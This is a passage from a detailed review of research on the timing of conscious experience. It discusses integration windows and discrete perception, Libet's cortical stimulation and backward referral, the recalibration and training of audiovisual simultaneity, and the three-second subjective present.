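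Among other things, Turner and colleagues suggest checking whether people really cannot tell a stream with two cancelling offsets from a stream of straight lines. Researchers had assumed that when two beeps make one flash look like two, the extra flash looks just like a real one, until experiments showed that people could reliably tell them apart. Confidence ratings might reveal a similar difference here. If people were less sure about cancelled offsets than about straight lines, some trace of the separate offsets would have affected their judgement.

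Another suggestion is to study speech, where listeners often need later sounds to identify earlier ones. Gwilliams and colleagues found evidence that the brain waits about 450 ms before settling on one interpretation of an ambiguous sound, such as one between "b" and "p". Turner and colleagues think this could make slow consciousness more plausible, at least for speech. But this evidence raises the same question as the vernier experiments, because a listener might hear an unclear sound at once and only later hear it as a "b".

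### From a window to a delay, and from a delay to steps

An integration window shows how late the brain can still revise its estimate of a feature. To infer from this when the person experiences the feature, we have to assume that people experience only final estimates. The two-stage model makes this assumption, while Phillips and the timeline theorists deny it. Someone who already accepts the model can therefore reasonably infer a delay in experience from an integration window, but this inference cannot be the main reason for accepting the model.

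Experience could be delayed and still be continuous, like a delayed broadcast. The case for discreteness depends on the edge near 450 ms. The evidence for that edge concerns which offsets combine, so it supports frames in processing, with the limits already mentioned. The edge might also come from memory, if people divide what they remember of the stream into a beginning and an end. This is a serious possibility because they had to report one part or the other.

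Fekete and colleagues argued in 2018 that a continuous account could explain the data then offered in support of discrete perception. Fused verniers are a good example. Herzog and colleagues object that if perception smoothly averaged its input over time, people would see the first vernier, then a mixture, then the second. With an average taken over 400 ms, however, the mixture would last for most of that time, and either vernier would dominate only for brief moments at the start and end, which people might easily miss. The later experiments with three offsets are much harder to explain with a simple moving average.

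White's objection that frames should make experience jerky is more serious for windows of 450 ms than for frames of 100 ms, since the content would change only about twice a second. Herzog and colleagues answer that we cannot notice steps finer than our own resolution, just as a line of ink looks continuous although it consists of atoms. This answer is weak here, because people can easily notice changes much shorter than 450 ms. The model itself allows a better answer. If a percept contains motion and order as features, a single percept can present a whole half second of smooth movement. The two-stage model then becomes a version of the retentional model, in which a brief experience represents a longer stretch of time.

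It also has the same problem as Sprigge's separate blocks. Two events 20 ms apart may fall on either side of a window's edge, so that no single percept presents one as following the other. People watching the moving lines do not report a break in the motion around 450 ms, although the offsets stop combining there. Either the brain carries information about motion from one window into the next, or the edge applies to the offsets but not to everything people see.

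Discrete percepts would not imply gaps in consciousness either. Herzog and colleagues leave open whether each percept lasts until the next one replaces it, like the time on a digital watch, or disappears at once, leaving a gap before the next. They say that experiments can reveal only a percept's features, so a person would describe the moving lines the same way in either case.

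## Libet's stimulation of the exposed cortex

The two-stage model implies that people become conscious of what they see up to 450 ms after it happens. Benjamin Libet, a physiologist at the University of California, San Francisco, proposed a similar delay for touch in the 1960s, after stimulating the brains of awake patients and asking what they felt. He is better known for later experiments on when people become aware of deciding to move. *Decoding time from space* reviews those experiments as a continuation of his work on touch, but they raise separate questions.

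### Half a second of pulses

The patients were being treated at Mount Zion Hospital for Parkinson's disease, other movement disorders or severe chronic pain. Surgeons had made a small hole in the skull for the treatment, and through it they slid a thin strip of metal contacts over the surface of the somatosensory cortex. Brief electrical pulses there, usually 60 a second, produced a weak sensation on the opposite side of the body, commonly in the hand or arm.

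The weakest current that could produce a sensation did so only when the train of pulses lasted about half a second or more. When Libet's group shortened the train by 10 to 20 per cent, patients were certain they felt nothing. Lengthening it made the sensation last longer but did not make it stronger.

A single pulse to the skin is enough to produce a sensation, so this finding did not obviously apply to ordinary touch. Libet proposed that it does, because even a brief touch sets off prolonged activity in the cortex. People would feel the touch only after this activity had lasted up to half a second, a point Libet called *neuronal adequacy*, and so would experience the world about half a second late.

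Recordings from the cortex gave the idea some support. A touch on the hand produces an *evoked potential*, a series of voltage changes that begins after about 15 ms and can continue for 500 ms or more. Skin pulses too weak to feel produced only the early part. A single pulse to the thalamus, which relays touch signals to the cortex, produced a large early response, but patients felt nothing, even though the current was 20 times what was enough to produce a sensation in a train of pulses. But Gomes (2002), in *Problems in the Timing of Conscious Experience*, points out that even if the later activity is necessary, this does not show when the sensation begins.

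Masking provided further evidence. A cortical train that began 125 to 200 ms after a barely detectable skin pulse could stop most patients from feeling the pulse, and in one patient the gap was as long as 500 ms. If the train prevented the sensation, the patient had not yet felt the pulse when the train began. But as with visual masking, the train might instead have erased the patient's memory of briefly feeling the pulse. The result also applies only to very faint touches, because patients felt stronger pulses despite the train.

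### A touch that came first

People cannot report the clock time at which they felt something, but they can say which of two sensations came first. Libet, Wright and colleagues (1979), in *Subjective Referral of the Timing for a Conscious Sensory Experience*, therefore compared the timing of a touch with that of the sensation from the cortical train. That sensation could serve as a reference because it could not begin before the train had reached its minimum length.

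| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 ms | The cortical train begins |
| 200 ms | A pulse reaches the skin |
| 500 ms | The train is long enough, so the cortical sensation can begin |
| 700 ms | The skin sensation begins, if touch also needs 500 ms |

Patients mostly reported the touch first, even when it came 400 to 500 ms after the train had started. On Libet's original hypothesis, they should have felt the cortical sensation first. The researchers tested six patients this way, five of them during surgery, and each could give only a limited number of reports.

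Libet and colleagues suggested that a touch becomes conscious late but seems to have happened earlier. Because of the masking and the recordings, they rejected the obvious conclusion that a touch does not need half a second to become conscious.

### The time marker and the medial lemniscus

Their hypothesis, *backward referral*, is that the early part of the evoked potential acts as a time marker. When the sensation arises later, the brain automatically refers it back to this marker, so the touch seems to have occurred almost as soon as its signal reached the cortex. Pulses on the surface of the cortex produce no such early response, so the sensation they cause is not referred back and seems to begin when it actually does.

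Libet gave a good reason why a brain might work like this. Strong stimuli probably reach neuronal adequacy sooner than weak ones, so a firm touch and a light touch at the same moment would otherwise seem to come one after the other. The early response arrives after 10 to 20 ms whatever the strength, which would keep the two touches together. However, Gomes (1998) notes in *The Timing of Conscious Experience* that when two stimuli arrive simultaneously, people tend to experience the attended one first. The early responses presumably coincide in this case, so they do not always determine the order people perceive.

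The *medial lemniscus* is a bundle of nerve fibres that carries touch signals to the thalamus. Stimulating it also produces a sensation only after a long train of pulses, but every pulse produces the early response in the cortex. The hypothesis therefore implies that the sensation will seem to begin when the train begins, although it cannot arise until later.

To keep the sensations reliable, the researchers raised the current until a train needed about 200 ms instead of 500. The hypothesis then predicted the following reports:

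| When the train begins | Cortical train | Lemniscus train |
|---|---|---|
| 200 ms before the touch | Together, or touch first | Train first |
| With the touch | Touch first | Together |
| 200 ms after the touch | Touch first | Touch first |

Patients said which sensation began first or that the two began together. For comparison, they also judged pairs of touches. The researchers varied the interval at random and estimated how much later the sensation from brain stimulation seemed to begin than a touch in its place would have. A minus sign means it seemed to begin earlier.

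| Site and patient | Train needed | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Lemniscus, H.S. | 200–300 ms | −42 and +18 ms |
| Lemniscus, G.S. | 200 ms | −10 and −30 ms |
| Cortex, J.W. | 200 ms | 220 ms |
| Cortex, C.J. | 300 ms | 454 ms |
| Cortex, M.T. | 200–300 ms | 95 ms |

The pattern matches the prediction, but it comes from five patients. One block with a healthy volunteer contained only 50 trials, 10 of them with both stimuli at once. The researchers also kept the number of trials low for patients because such faint sensations demanded great concentration. Results from several other patients were consistent with this pattern, but the researchers judged them by inspection, without statistical tests.

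The figures for the cortex are particularly uncertain. M.T. compared the cortical sensation with a flash of light instead of a touch, and described a "hunch" that something was building up before feeling anything. C.J. never reported the cortical sensation first, because the researchers tested no interval longer than 200 ms although the train needed 300 ms. The estimate of 454 ms is far outside the range they tested. *The Interpretation of Libet's Results on the Timing of Conscious Events* (Gomes, 2002) discusses a reanalysis by Klein, who found that the shifts were unimpressive compared with the wide range of intervals at which patients answered "together".

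Patients' answers also depended on the type of pulse. When successive pulses on the cortex alternated between positive and negative, patients tended to answer "together" at every interval. Libet and colleagues suggested that the positive pulses reached deeper fibres and produced a weak time marker. This is possible, but they offered the explanation only after seeing the result.

### Build-up instead of delay

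In *On the Alleged Backwards Referral of Experiences*, the philosopher Patricia Churchland (1981) disputed both Libet's data and his interpretation, arguing that the results were insufficient to support backward referral. She also asked nine people to say "go" as soon as they were conscious of a skin pulse like Libet's. They took 358 ms on average. Allowing for the time needed to speak, Churchland concluded that they were conscious of the pulse within 200 ms. Libet replied that people can begin a spoken response unconsciously, just as they can begin to press a button. That is true, but it makes Libet's half-second very hard to test with any fast response.

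Churchland and later Ian Glynn also suggested that the cortical sensation might not begin as soon as the train is long enough to produce it. Gomes developed this into the most complete alternative, in which most of the train only builds up a state where later pulses can produce a sensation. The sensation then follows after a further delay, as it does after a touch.

Libet's own measurements support the idea of a build-up. When a train of pulses to the cortex had to last 200 ms to produce a sensation, patients said that a 500 ms train felt as long as a 300 ms train to the skin, so the first 200 ms added nothing to the length of the sensation.

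Suppose a cortical train needs 500 ms to become effective, and a sensation follows 200 ms after either an effective train or a touch. The cortical sensation then begins 700 ms after the train starts. A touch at 200 ms is felt at 400 ms, so the patient feels it first, as Libet's patients did. A touch at 500 ms is felt at 700 ms, and the two sensations seem simultaneous. Any other delay gives the same order if it is equal for both. No referral is needed to explain this order, which looked reversed only because Libet counted from the start of the train.

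Libet objected that the apparent lag of the cortical sensation matched the length of train required, whether 500 or 200 ms, and that changing the cortical train could not alter the delay after a touch. Gomes replies that the delay after a touch does not have to change. If a train of only 200 ms is required, the cortical sensation in the example begins at 400 ms instead of 700, and its lag behind a simultaneous touch falls from 500 to 200 ms.

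Libet also argued against a gradual build-up on other grounds. Currents below the minimum never produced a sensation, even over 5 seconds, and neither did a single very strong pulse to the lemniscus. Recordings also showed no progressive change in the cortex during a train of pulses. Gomes answers that a build-up could require a minimum current, that each pulse could add only a limited amount, and that surface electrodes may miss the relevant activity.

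The lemniscus is harder for the critics to explain. If its train needed 200 ms and the usual delay followed, patients should have felt a simultaneous touch about 200 ms earlier. They reported the two together. The critics offered several explanations:

- **Glynn** proposed that the required train plus the later delay came to the same total for the lemniscus and the skin. The skin trains needed only 17 to 33 ms, so the later delays would have to be very different.
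- **Churchland** proposed that a touch takes about 100 ms to become conscious and the lemniscus sensation 200 ms, a difference too small for patients to notice. Gomes objects that, without a further delay after the cortical train, this would predict the same reports for the cortex and the lemniscus.
- **Susan Pockett**, in *On subjective back-referral and how long it takes to become conscious* (2002), concluded that stimuli take only 80 ms to reach consciousness. Pockett's account relies on *facilitation*, in which each pulse makes the next more effective. This could also have carried over from one trial to the next and shortened the train that the lemniscus needed without Libet noticing. Gomes accepts the facilitation within a train but doubts the carry-over, which should have affected the cortex too.

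Gomes offers two explanations of his own. The cortex responds to every pulse to the lemniscus, and these responses may prepare it so well that the sensation follows almost at once. Alternatively, the touches may have taken longer to become conscious, because weaker stimuli probably do. The two lemniscus patients received faint trains of skin pulses, whereas J.W. and C.J. received single pulses well above threshold. On either explanation, a faint touch would take at least 230 ms to reach consciousness.

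Libet replied that the delay should be the same after any stimulus that is just strong enough to be felt, and that the faint skin trains could have added at most 33 ms. Gomes rightly answers that 33 ms is how long such a train must last to be felt, not how long the feeling takes to arise. The first explanation has little independent support, but the second is based on a real flaw, because the comparison between cortex and lemniscus was also a comparison between clear and faint touches.

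Libet also cited a patient with damage to the touch pathway on one side, who felt touches on that side 200 to 400 ms late. Losing the time marker would explain this delay, but so would damage that slowed the arrival of the sensation.

### Dating a sensation and moving it in time

Dennett and Kinsbourne distinguish two readings of the phrase "referred backwards in time". The modest reading is that the sensation occurs late but carries an earlier date, like the letters in the treaty story. The extreme reading is that the sensation itself moves back to the earlier time. They argue that Libet wavered between the two, because he compared referral to the familiar way we feel a touch at the finger rather than in the brain, but also called it a challenge to the theory that mental states are brain states.

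Dennett and Kinsbourne also doubt, as they do for colour phi, that there is an exact moment when a sensation becomes conscious. Libet admitted that no method could find the clock time of an experience, and preferred to let patients report at leisure, within a few seconds. Dennett and Kinsbourne reply that this delay leaves time for an Orwellian revision of memory. Libet had considered a similar suggestion from Donald MacKay, that patients might misjudge the timing only when they recall it. He could not exclude this, but thought it simpler to suppose that the brain uses the time marker when the sensation first arises.

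In a 1977 book with the philosopher Karl Popper, the neurophysiologist John Eccles took backward referral as evidence that the mind is independent of the brain. This does not follow even if Libet's hypothesis is correct. The patients reported only the order of two sensations, and the modest reading is enough to explain their reports. No result shows that a sensation occurred before the brain activity that produced it. Under Libet's hypothesis, a physical signal, the early response in the cortex, also determines how far back the sensation is referred, so the hypothesis gives little support to the claim that the mind refers sensations back without the brain. In *The Experimental Evidence for Subjective Referral of a Sensory Experience*, Libet (1981) stated that referral violates no principle of neurophysiology.

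### Sensations from modern implants

Engineers who want to give prosthetic hands a sense of touch need to know how quickly people feel stimulation of the cortex. In *Direct stimulation of somatosensory cortex results in slower reaction times*, Caldwell, Cronin and colleagues (2019) tested four people with epilepsy who had electrodes on the surface of the brain. The participants pressed a button as soon as they felt either a touch on the hand or a sensation from a train of pulses to the cortex.

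| Patient | Median response to touch | Median response to a 200 ms cortical train |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 313 ms | 459 ms |
| 2 | 198 ms | 254 ms |
| 3 | 222 ms | 442 ms |
| 4 | 201 ms | 408 ms |

Cortical stimulation was slower in every participant, although the researchers had expected it to be faster because it bypasses the nerves of the arm. They suggest that the current excites an unnatural mixture of neurons, including ones that inhibit others, and mostly misses the deeper area where touch signals arrive. The delay may therefore come from the method of stimulation, and this possibility weakens Libet's inference from the cortex to ordinary touch.

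Patient 2, who received a current much further above threshold than the others, responded fastest. Train length had no significant effect on response times in the three patients who received trains of different lengths. Both Libet and Gomes could expect this, because at a given current a train becomes effective at the same moment however long it continues. But patient 3 responded to only 1 of 40 trains lasting 100 ms, and patient 4 to only 3 of 40. Caldwell and colleagues also cite later work in which 250 ms, half of Libet's figure, was long enough near threshold.

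These were reaction times, which Libet did not accept as a measure of experience. Christie, Osborn and colleagues (2022), in *Perceived Timing of Cutaneous Vibration and Intracortical Microstimulation of Human Somatosensory Cortex*, measured both reaction times and perceived order. Their participant, a 50-year-old man with paralysis, had tiny electrodes in his somatosensory cortex and could still feel his fingertips. The researchers adjusted a vibration on his hand until it felt as strong as the stimulation. He said "now" 48 ms later for stimulation than for vibration when both were strong, and 90 ms later when both were weaker.

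In the other task, he said which of the two came first, with either one leading by up to 500 ms. Strong stimulation showed no significant lag behind vibration. This gives only slight support to Libet's distinction between reacting to a stimulus and experiencing its timing, because the shortest interval the researchers tested was 50 ms, about the size of the lag in the participant's reactions.

The result shows that sensations from direct stimulation of the cortex need not seem hundreds of milliseconds late. But it does not refute backward referral, because a short train of strong pulses inside the cortex may be enough to produce a sensation, and the pulses might also excite the incoming fibres that Libet thought provided the time marker. Christie and colleagues note that in monkeys, reactions to such stimulation matched reactions to touch only when high currents were passed through at least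 four electrodes at once.

### What is left of the half-second

Weak stimulation of the cortex has to continue for some time before people feel it, but the time required is not fixed at half a second. With stronger currents it falls to perhaps 100 ms, and at 8 pulses a second it rises to between 5 and 10 seconds. Ordinary touch clearly doesn't take 5 seconds to become conscious, so it need not take half a second either. *Consciousness, decision making, and volition* similarly attributes the half-second to stimuli near the threshold of detection.

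For touch, the masking results suggest a delay of at least 125 to 200 ms for very faint pulses, if the cortical train prevented the sensation rather than erasing the memory of it. Clearer touches may take less time. The estimate of 350 ms for vision therefore has to be supported by visual evidence. Balsdon and Jovanovic, in *What's taking so long for conscious vision?*, discuss a suggested lower limit of 400 ms and question whether conscious vision needs a strict limit.

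The modest form of backward referral remains possible. Klein thinks the data are weak but that the brain would benefit from such a mechanism, because it could line up signals that take different times to process. The main evidence for Libet's particular time marker is still the lemniscus result, which came from two patients.

Libet and colleagues described a better test, which they could not carry out. A single pulse to the lemniscus produces a large early response in the cortex but no sensation. If that early response is a time marker, adding a pulse at the start of a cortical train should make the cortical sensation seem to begin 200 ms or more earlier than usual. The patient would need one electrode in the lemniscus and another over exactly the part of the cortex that receives its signals. The skin stimulus could stay the same throughout, which would remove the difference between faint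 and clear touches.

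## Training and adaptation of perceived simultaneity

Libet's patients compared two sensations whose signals had reached the cortex by different routes. Anyone who watches and listens at the same time faces a similar problem. When a ball bounces, its light reaches an observer almost at once, but its sound takes about 3 ms per metre. However, the ear converts its input into nerve signals more quickly than the eye does, so brain activity begins about 30 to 50 ms earlier for a sound than for a light that arrives at the same moment. The two delays cancel only when the ball is about 10 to 17 metres away. The brain receives the sound first if the ball bounces across a table, but at least 250 ms after the light if it bounces 100 metres away.

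People rarely notice these differences, partly because they judge events to be simultaneous across a range of time gaps. Experience can shift this range within minutes and narrow it within a day, which is hard to explain if a fixed neural clock determines what seems simultaneous.

### The width of the temporal binding window

Researchers usually define the *temporal binding window* as the range of gaps between a sight and a sound that people call simultaneous at least 75 per cent of the time. Its measured width depends on the method. In *Perceptual training of audiovisual simultaneity judgments generalizes across spatial locations*, Bruns, Paumen and Röder (2025) presented two flash-and-noise pairs on each trial, one synchronous and one with a gap of up to 300 ms, and asked people which was synchronous. This gave a window about 220 to 230 ms wide, counting both sides of true synchrony. *Cross-modal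 correspondence between auditory pitch and visual elevation modulates audiovisual temporal recalibration* reports windows of about 450 ms, also for simple stimuli.

According to *The Natural Statistics of Audiovisual Speech*, the mouth starts to move 100 to 300 ms before the voice begins, and listeners don't notice a mismatch until the voice is more than 250 ms late. With artificial stimuli, they can detect a mismatch as small as 20 ms. That is far smaller than the windows above, so people must often be able to detect gaps between stimuli that they would still call simultaneous.

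### Adaptation to a constant lag

In 2004, groups led by Waka Fujisaki and Jean Vroomen reported that a few minutes of exposure to sights and sounds that are out of sync changes which pairs seem simultaneous. Fujisaki's group tested seven people, including three of its own members. For three minutes, participants saw a ring flash repeatedly and heard a tone at a constant lag. They then judged whether pairs of flashes and tones were simultaneous, with gaps of up to 412 ms in either direction. Before each pair, they were exposed to the constant lag again for 10 seconds.

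The researchers estimated each person's *point of subjective simultaneity*, the gap at the centre of the range the person called simultaneous. After exposure to tones that came 235 ms after the flash, the flash led by 27 ms at this point. After exposure to tones that came 235 ms before the flash, the tone led by 32 ms. The 59 ms difference is about an eighth of the 470 ms between the two lags. It was just as large in the first 13 test trials, so three minutes of exposure had been enough to produce it. Fujisaki's group suggested that the shift is small because a lifetime of normal sights and sounds outweighs a few minutes of unusual ones.

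A lag of 235 ms produced nearly the largest shift. People seldom called a flash and tone at this lag simultaneous, but they usually said the two were related. This suggests that people adapt to a lag when the two events seem to have one cause. *Precision-based causal inference modulates audiovisual temporal recalibration* develops this idea mathematically. In its model, the brain estimates the true gap partly from how likely the sight and sound are to share a source, then adjusts for the difference between that estimate and the gap it measured. *Coupling Causal Inference and Cross-Modal Recalibration*, a 2026 review, describes a similar pattern for location, where moderate mismatches between sight and sound cause the most adaptation and large ones may cause less.

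### Recalibration after a single trial

Van der Burg, Alais and Cass found that people can recalibrate their sense of simultaneity without an adaptation period. In *Rapid recalibration to audiovisual asynchrony* (2013), they sorted ordinary simultaneity judgements by what had happened on the previous trial. At the point of subjective simultaneity, the light led the sound by 35 ms if the light had come first on the previous trial, and by 15 ms if the sound had. The shift occurred whether or not people had perceived the previous pair as synchronous, and whether or not they had been required to respond to it.

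The same group later combined the two procedures in *Audiovisual temporal recalibration occurs independently at two different time scales*. People saw and heard 235 pairs with a lag of 200 ms over about three minutes, then judged 98 pairs with varying lags. The long exposure and the most recent trial affected their judgements independently.

*Rapid temporal recalibration is unique to audiovisual stimuli* reports tests of all three pairings of sight, sound and touch in the same people, in which only sight with sound produced the single-trial shift. Yamamoto, Miyazaki and colleagues (2012), in *Bayesian Calibration of Simultaneity in Audiovisual Temporal Order Judgments*, note that with touch even repeated exposure moves judgements in the opposite direction. These differences would be unexpected if a single mechanism aligned all the senses.

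### Effects that seem to come before their causes

Adaptation can also seem to reverse the order of an action and its result. Stetson and colleagues (2006) had people press a button that produced a flash 135 ms later. When the experimenters removed the delay, people often thought the flash had come before they pressed. According to *Motor-Sensory Recalibration Modulates Perceived Simultaneity of Cross-Modal Events at Different Distances*, this adaptation reaches full strength within about 20 trials. In a later test without button presses, a related shift in the perceived timing of sights and sounds lasted for about 35 trials.

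*The critical events for motor-sensory temporal recalibration* reports that the effect was much weaker when the button was pushed against the person's finger, so a regular delay between touch and flash is not enough to explain it. In *Effect before Cause*, Heron, Hanson and Whitaker (2009) found shifts of similar size for different senses, and the shift remained when people adapted with one sense and were tested with another. They propose that the brain expects the results of an action to be immediate and adjusts perceived timing to fit, provided the action could plausibly have caused the event.

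If people really perceive the flash first, the order the brain represents clearly differs from the order of events. But someone used to a pause after each press might instead infer from the lack of a pause that the flash came first.

### Changed perception or changed criteria

In 2011, Yarrow and colleagues questioned whether studies across the field had shown a change in perceived timing or only in how people judge it. To judge simultaneity, a person needs two criteria, one for how far the light may lead and one for how far the sound may lead. Suppose someone accepts gaps of up to 100 ms in either direction, so that the midpoint is zero. If exposure to late tones makes that person accept light leads of up to 150 ms, the midpoint moves to 25 ms, even though every pair looks and sounds as it did before. The averaged results from Fujisaki's group fit this account well, since the range of gaps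 that people called simultaneous grew mainly in the direction of the lag they had adapted to.

Two findings suggest that long exposure does more than change people's criterion for simultaneity. Fujisaki's group also used a display in which two balls meet and seem either to pass through each other or to bounce. A sound near the moment of contact makes a bounce more likely. Adaptation shifted the timing at which sounds had this effect by 48 ms, although nobody had to judge simultaneity. The timing also shifted when people had adapted to rings and tones instead of balls. In *Sensory adaptation for timing perception*, Roseboom, Linares and Nishida (2015) found that repeated exposure changed how well people could tell different time gaps apart, which a change of criterion alone would not do.

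The evidence on single trials suggests the opposite. Roseboom (2019), in *Serial dependence in timing perception*, tested 20 people on each of three tasks: judging whether a flash and a beep were simultaneous, saying which came first, and estimating the gap in milliseconds. If one mismatched pair changes perception of the next, the point of subjective simultaneity should move in the same direction in all three tasks. In the table, positive numbers mean that the flash comes first.

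| Task | After a trial with sound first | After a trial with light first | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous or not | 28 ms | 46 ms | +18 ms |
| Which came first | 5 ms | −23 ms | −28 ms |
| Size of the gap | 87 ms | 43 ms | −44 ms |

The simultaneity task reproduced the earlier result, but judgements in the other two tasks shifted in the opposite direction. After a trial with the light first, people were more likely to say that the light came first on the next trial. Roseboom suggests that recent experience shifts estimates of timing towards what people have just perceived, and that in the simultaneity task it shifts the criteria instead. A habit of repeating the previous answer could also explain the two reversed shifts. None of these explanations requires that a single trial resynchronises the senses.

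Trials with the light first produce larger shifts than trials with the sound first, which Van der Burg and colleagues took as evidence against response bias. But response bias could still explain this difference if each side of the window has its own criterion and one is more flexible than the other. Brain recordings also suggest that the effect arises late in processing. In *Event Related Potentials Index Rapid Recalibration to Audiovisual Temporal Asynchrony*, the previous trial affected brain responses only from about 125 ms after the second stimulus. For speech, Simon, Nidiffer and Wallace (2018), in *Single Trial Plasticity in Evidence Accumulation Underlies Rapid Recalibration*, trace the effect to how people accumulate evidence for a decision.

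In Roseboom's account of long exposure, which also differs from the usual one, adaptation makes neighbouring gaps seem further from the adapted one, much as staring at a tilted line makes an upright one look tilted the other way. After exposure to a light lead of 200 ms, a lead of 120 ms might seem like 100 ms. People would then judge more light-first pairs to be simultaneous, but the brain may be sharpening its sensitivity around a common gap instead of removing it.

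### Training with feedback

Powers, Hillock and Wallace showed in 2009 that people can learn to narrow the window of time within which they perceive a sight and a sound as simultaneous. *Generalization of multisensory perceptual learning* (Powers, Hillock-Dunn and Wallace, 2016) describes the training. Students judged the timing of flashes and beeps up to 150 ms apart and saw a happy or sad face after each answer. They trained for an hour a day over five days. Their windows narrowed markedly and were still narrow a week later.

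A control group that received the same stimuli without feedback ended up with wider windows. The original explanation was that people came to expect synchrony because synchronous pairs were unusually common during exposure. *Changing the Tendency to Integrate the Senses* points out that the trained group had the same proportion of synchronous pairs, so if that explanation is right, feedback must have outweighed their effect.

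Bruns and colleagues replicated the narrowing with a single session of 360 trials, all on one side of the head. A day later, the average window for 33 people had shrunk from 234 to 195 ms on the trained side and from 221 to 193 ms on the other. The two improvements did not differ significantly. Most of the narrowing was at intervals where the light came first. Earlier studies had found narrowing the day after training but not immediately after it, and no further gain from more sessions. Sleep may therefore help to consolidate the learning.

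The window also narrows with age. Hillock-Dunn and Wallace found in 2012 that it remains wider than an adult's into adolescence. Noel, De Niear and colleagues later studied both the window and single-trial recalibration across a wide range of ages in *Audiovisual Simultaneity Judgment and Rapid Recalibration throughout the Lifespan* (2016). Meta-analyses have found wider windows in people with autism or schizophrenia, so some researchers hope training could help them.

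Horsfall, Wuerger and Meyer (2021), in *Narrowing of the Audiovisual Temporal Binding Window Due To Perceptual Training*, trained 32 people with either bright or dim flashes. Only training with bright flashes narrowed the window, and the improvement did not carry over to dim ones. Here too, a shift in decision criteria could explain the improvement. Bruns and colleagues' design is much less open to this objection. Their participants had to choose the synchronous pair from two, so a greater readiness to answer "not simultaneous" would not have helped. However, the study had no untrained control group, and some of the gain could have come from taking the test twice. Bruns and colleagues reply that people in earlier studies improved only if they received feedback.

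If training sharpened a general sense of timing between sight and sound, it should improve other tasks. The results are mixed:

- **The sound-induced flash illusion:** Powers and colleagues found that training did not make people less likely to see one flash as two when they heard two beeps.
- **Two real flashes:** The same people became better at recognising two flashes 50 ms apart. Their sensitivity (d′) rose by about 0.4, with no significant change in bias. In people trained to judge one pair at a time, those whose windows narrowed most gained most, but this was not so in people trained to choose between two pairs.
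- **Speech:** Bruns and colleagues cite evidence that training with flashes and beeps does not carry over to speech, or the reverse. But Zerr, Freihorst and colleagues (2019), in *Brief Sensory Training Narrows the Temporal Binding Window*, report a lasting improvement in the perception of speech that people could both see and hear.
- **Location:** McGovern, Roudaia and colleagues (2016), in *Perceptual learning shapes multisensory causal inference via two distinct mechanisms*, found that training on timing narrowed the temporal window but not the range of distances over which people combine sights and sounds.

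Bruns and colleagues suggest that training transfers to other tasks only when it stays difficult, with gaps set at each person's threshold. This may explain some of the disagreement. *Change of rapid temporal recalibration magnitude for audiovisual asynchrony* (Takeshima, 2023) also reports smaller single-trial shifts after training had narrowed the window, but this was a preliminary study with only one group.

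### A man who heard voices before he saw lips move

PH, a retired pilot aged 67, first thought that his television programmes were badly dubbed. Then he noticed the same mismatch in conversation. He heard people speak before he saw their lips move, and heard his own voice before he felt his jaw move. Scans showed two small areas of damage deep in the brain, one of them on a pathway connected to early hearing.

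Freeman, Ipser and colleagues (2013), in *Sight and sound out of synch*, gave PH two tasks with the same film clips. In the first, he judged whether the voice or the lip movement came first, and he could not tell when the voice came 210 ms after the lip movement. The second used the McGurk effect, in which seeing lips form one syllable changes which syllable people hear. For PH, this effect was strongest when the voice came 240 ms before the lip movement. Sound therefore seemed to run ahead of vision when he judged order, but behind it when he understood speech. His order judgements were almost exactly right for flashes paired with bursts of noise, so the problem with order was specific to speech.

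The same conflict appeared in healthy people. Among 37 of them, those who needed the voice to come late to perceive synchrony tended to need it early for the strongest McGurk effect (a correlation of −0.47). The correlation was −0.54 in a second experiment, which used the bouncing balls and 24 new people. Ten of the 37 reported the same order on more than three quarters of the synchronous trials. PH's McGurk results were significantly unusual, but his results for order were not.

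Freeman and colleagues propose that each mechanism in the brain receives sights and sounds with its own delays, and that the brain judges each mechanism's timing against the average across all of them. On this account, if one mechanism receives sound unusually late, the average moves later, and sound in the healthy mechanisms then seems early. PH's two values average −15 ms, which is close to true synchrony.

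Subtracting a shared average produces negative correlations automatically. For N independent clocks that vary equally, the correlation between any two after the subtraction is

−1/(N − 1).

A correlation of about −0.5 therefore implies only three clocks, and perhaps fewer, because noise in the measurements weakens correlations. That is a small number for a theory about the whole brain, and would make more sense if the average covered only a few mechanisms handling the same stimuli. The group's later study, *Sight and sound persistently out of synch*, fits this, as it found no negative correlation when the two tasks used very different stimuli. It also found that each person's timing was stable, so the differences between people are not just noise.

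The clock theory is still speculative, but the disagreement between tasks makes it hard to measure when a person experiences sight and sound as simultaneous. PH's order judgements matched his experience of voices, so they seem the better guide to what he experienced. However, the McGurk effect also changes what people hear, and its timing was different.

### What neural timing could still determine

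Nerve conduction speed sets the raw delays, and these experiments provide no evidence that training changes it. The centre of the window is more flexible, but only within limits. Minutes of exposure moved it by tens of milliseconds, yet PH still heard voices early despite long experience of ordinary conversation, to which he should have adapted if people could recalibrate without limit.

The alpha rhythm is unlikely to set the window's width. If the window always lasted a fixed number of alpha cycles, a reduction from 234 to 195 ms would require the rhythm to speed up overnight by a fifth, from 10 to 12 cycles per second. This increase is more than twice the standard deviation between people. Bruns and colleagues did not record the rhythm, but such a large change would be surprising because a person's alpha frequency is fairly stable. Random variation in when signals arrive could still set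 a minimum width that training cannot reduce.

Temporal resolution within a single sense may be harder to change, although training helped people recognise two flashes 50 ms apart. This improvement at one gap does not show how small a gap people could learn to detect.

The training results also count against treating the binding window as a perceptual frame. If the window were a frame of 200 ms or more, flashes and beeps 50 to 150 ms apart would often seem simultaneous, and all information about their order would be lost. Yet people improved after practising with these gaps. Either one session shortened the frame, or their brains had already kept the information and they learned to use it. The second explanation is simpler, and it would mean that a 200 ms binding window does not show that experience has a 200 ms grain.

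## Observations of a three-second window in perception and behaviour

The windows described so far last less than half a second, but a spoken phrase or a bar of music can last several times as long and still seem to form a unit. In *A hypothesis concerning timing in the brain* (1990), the Munich psychologist Ernst Pöppel, Ruhnau and colleagues proposed that the brain processes its input in units of 30 to 40 ms, which is about how far apart two events need to be for people to tell which came first. They also proposed that the brain can link successive units for up to about 3 seconds, binding events into what Pöppel calls the *subjective present*.

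Pöppel also holds that the longer window is automatic and *pre-semantic*, meaning that its length does not depend on its content. *In the jungle of time* (2014) suggests that the window exists so that the brain can compare one state with the next, which requires keeping a record of the first.

Pöppel describes 3 seconds as an operating range rather than an exact value. This is reasonable for a biological process, but it makes the proposal hard to refute, as White (2017) notes in the critical review *The three-second "subjective present"*. Still, if one automatic mechanism sets the window, different tasks should give similar estimates of its length, and distraction should have no effect within it.

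### Reproducing intervals

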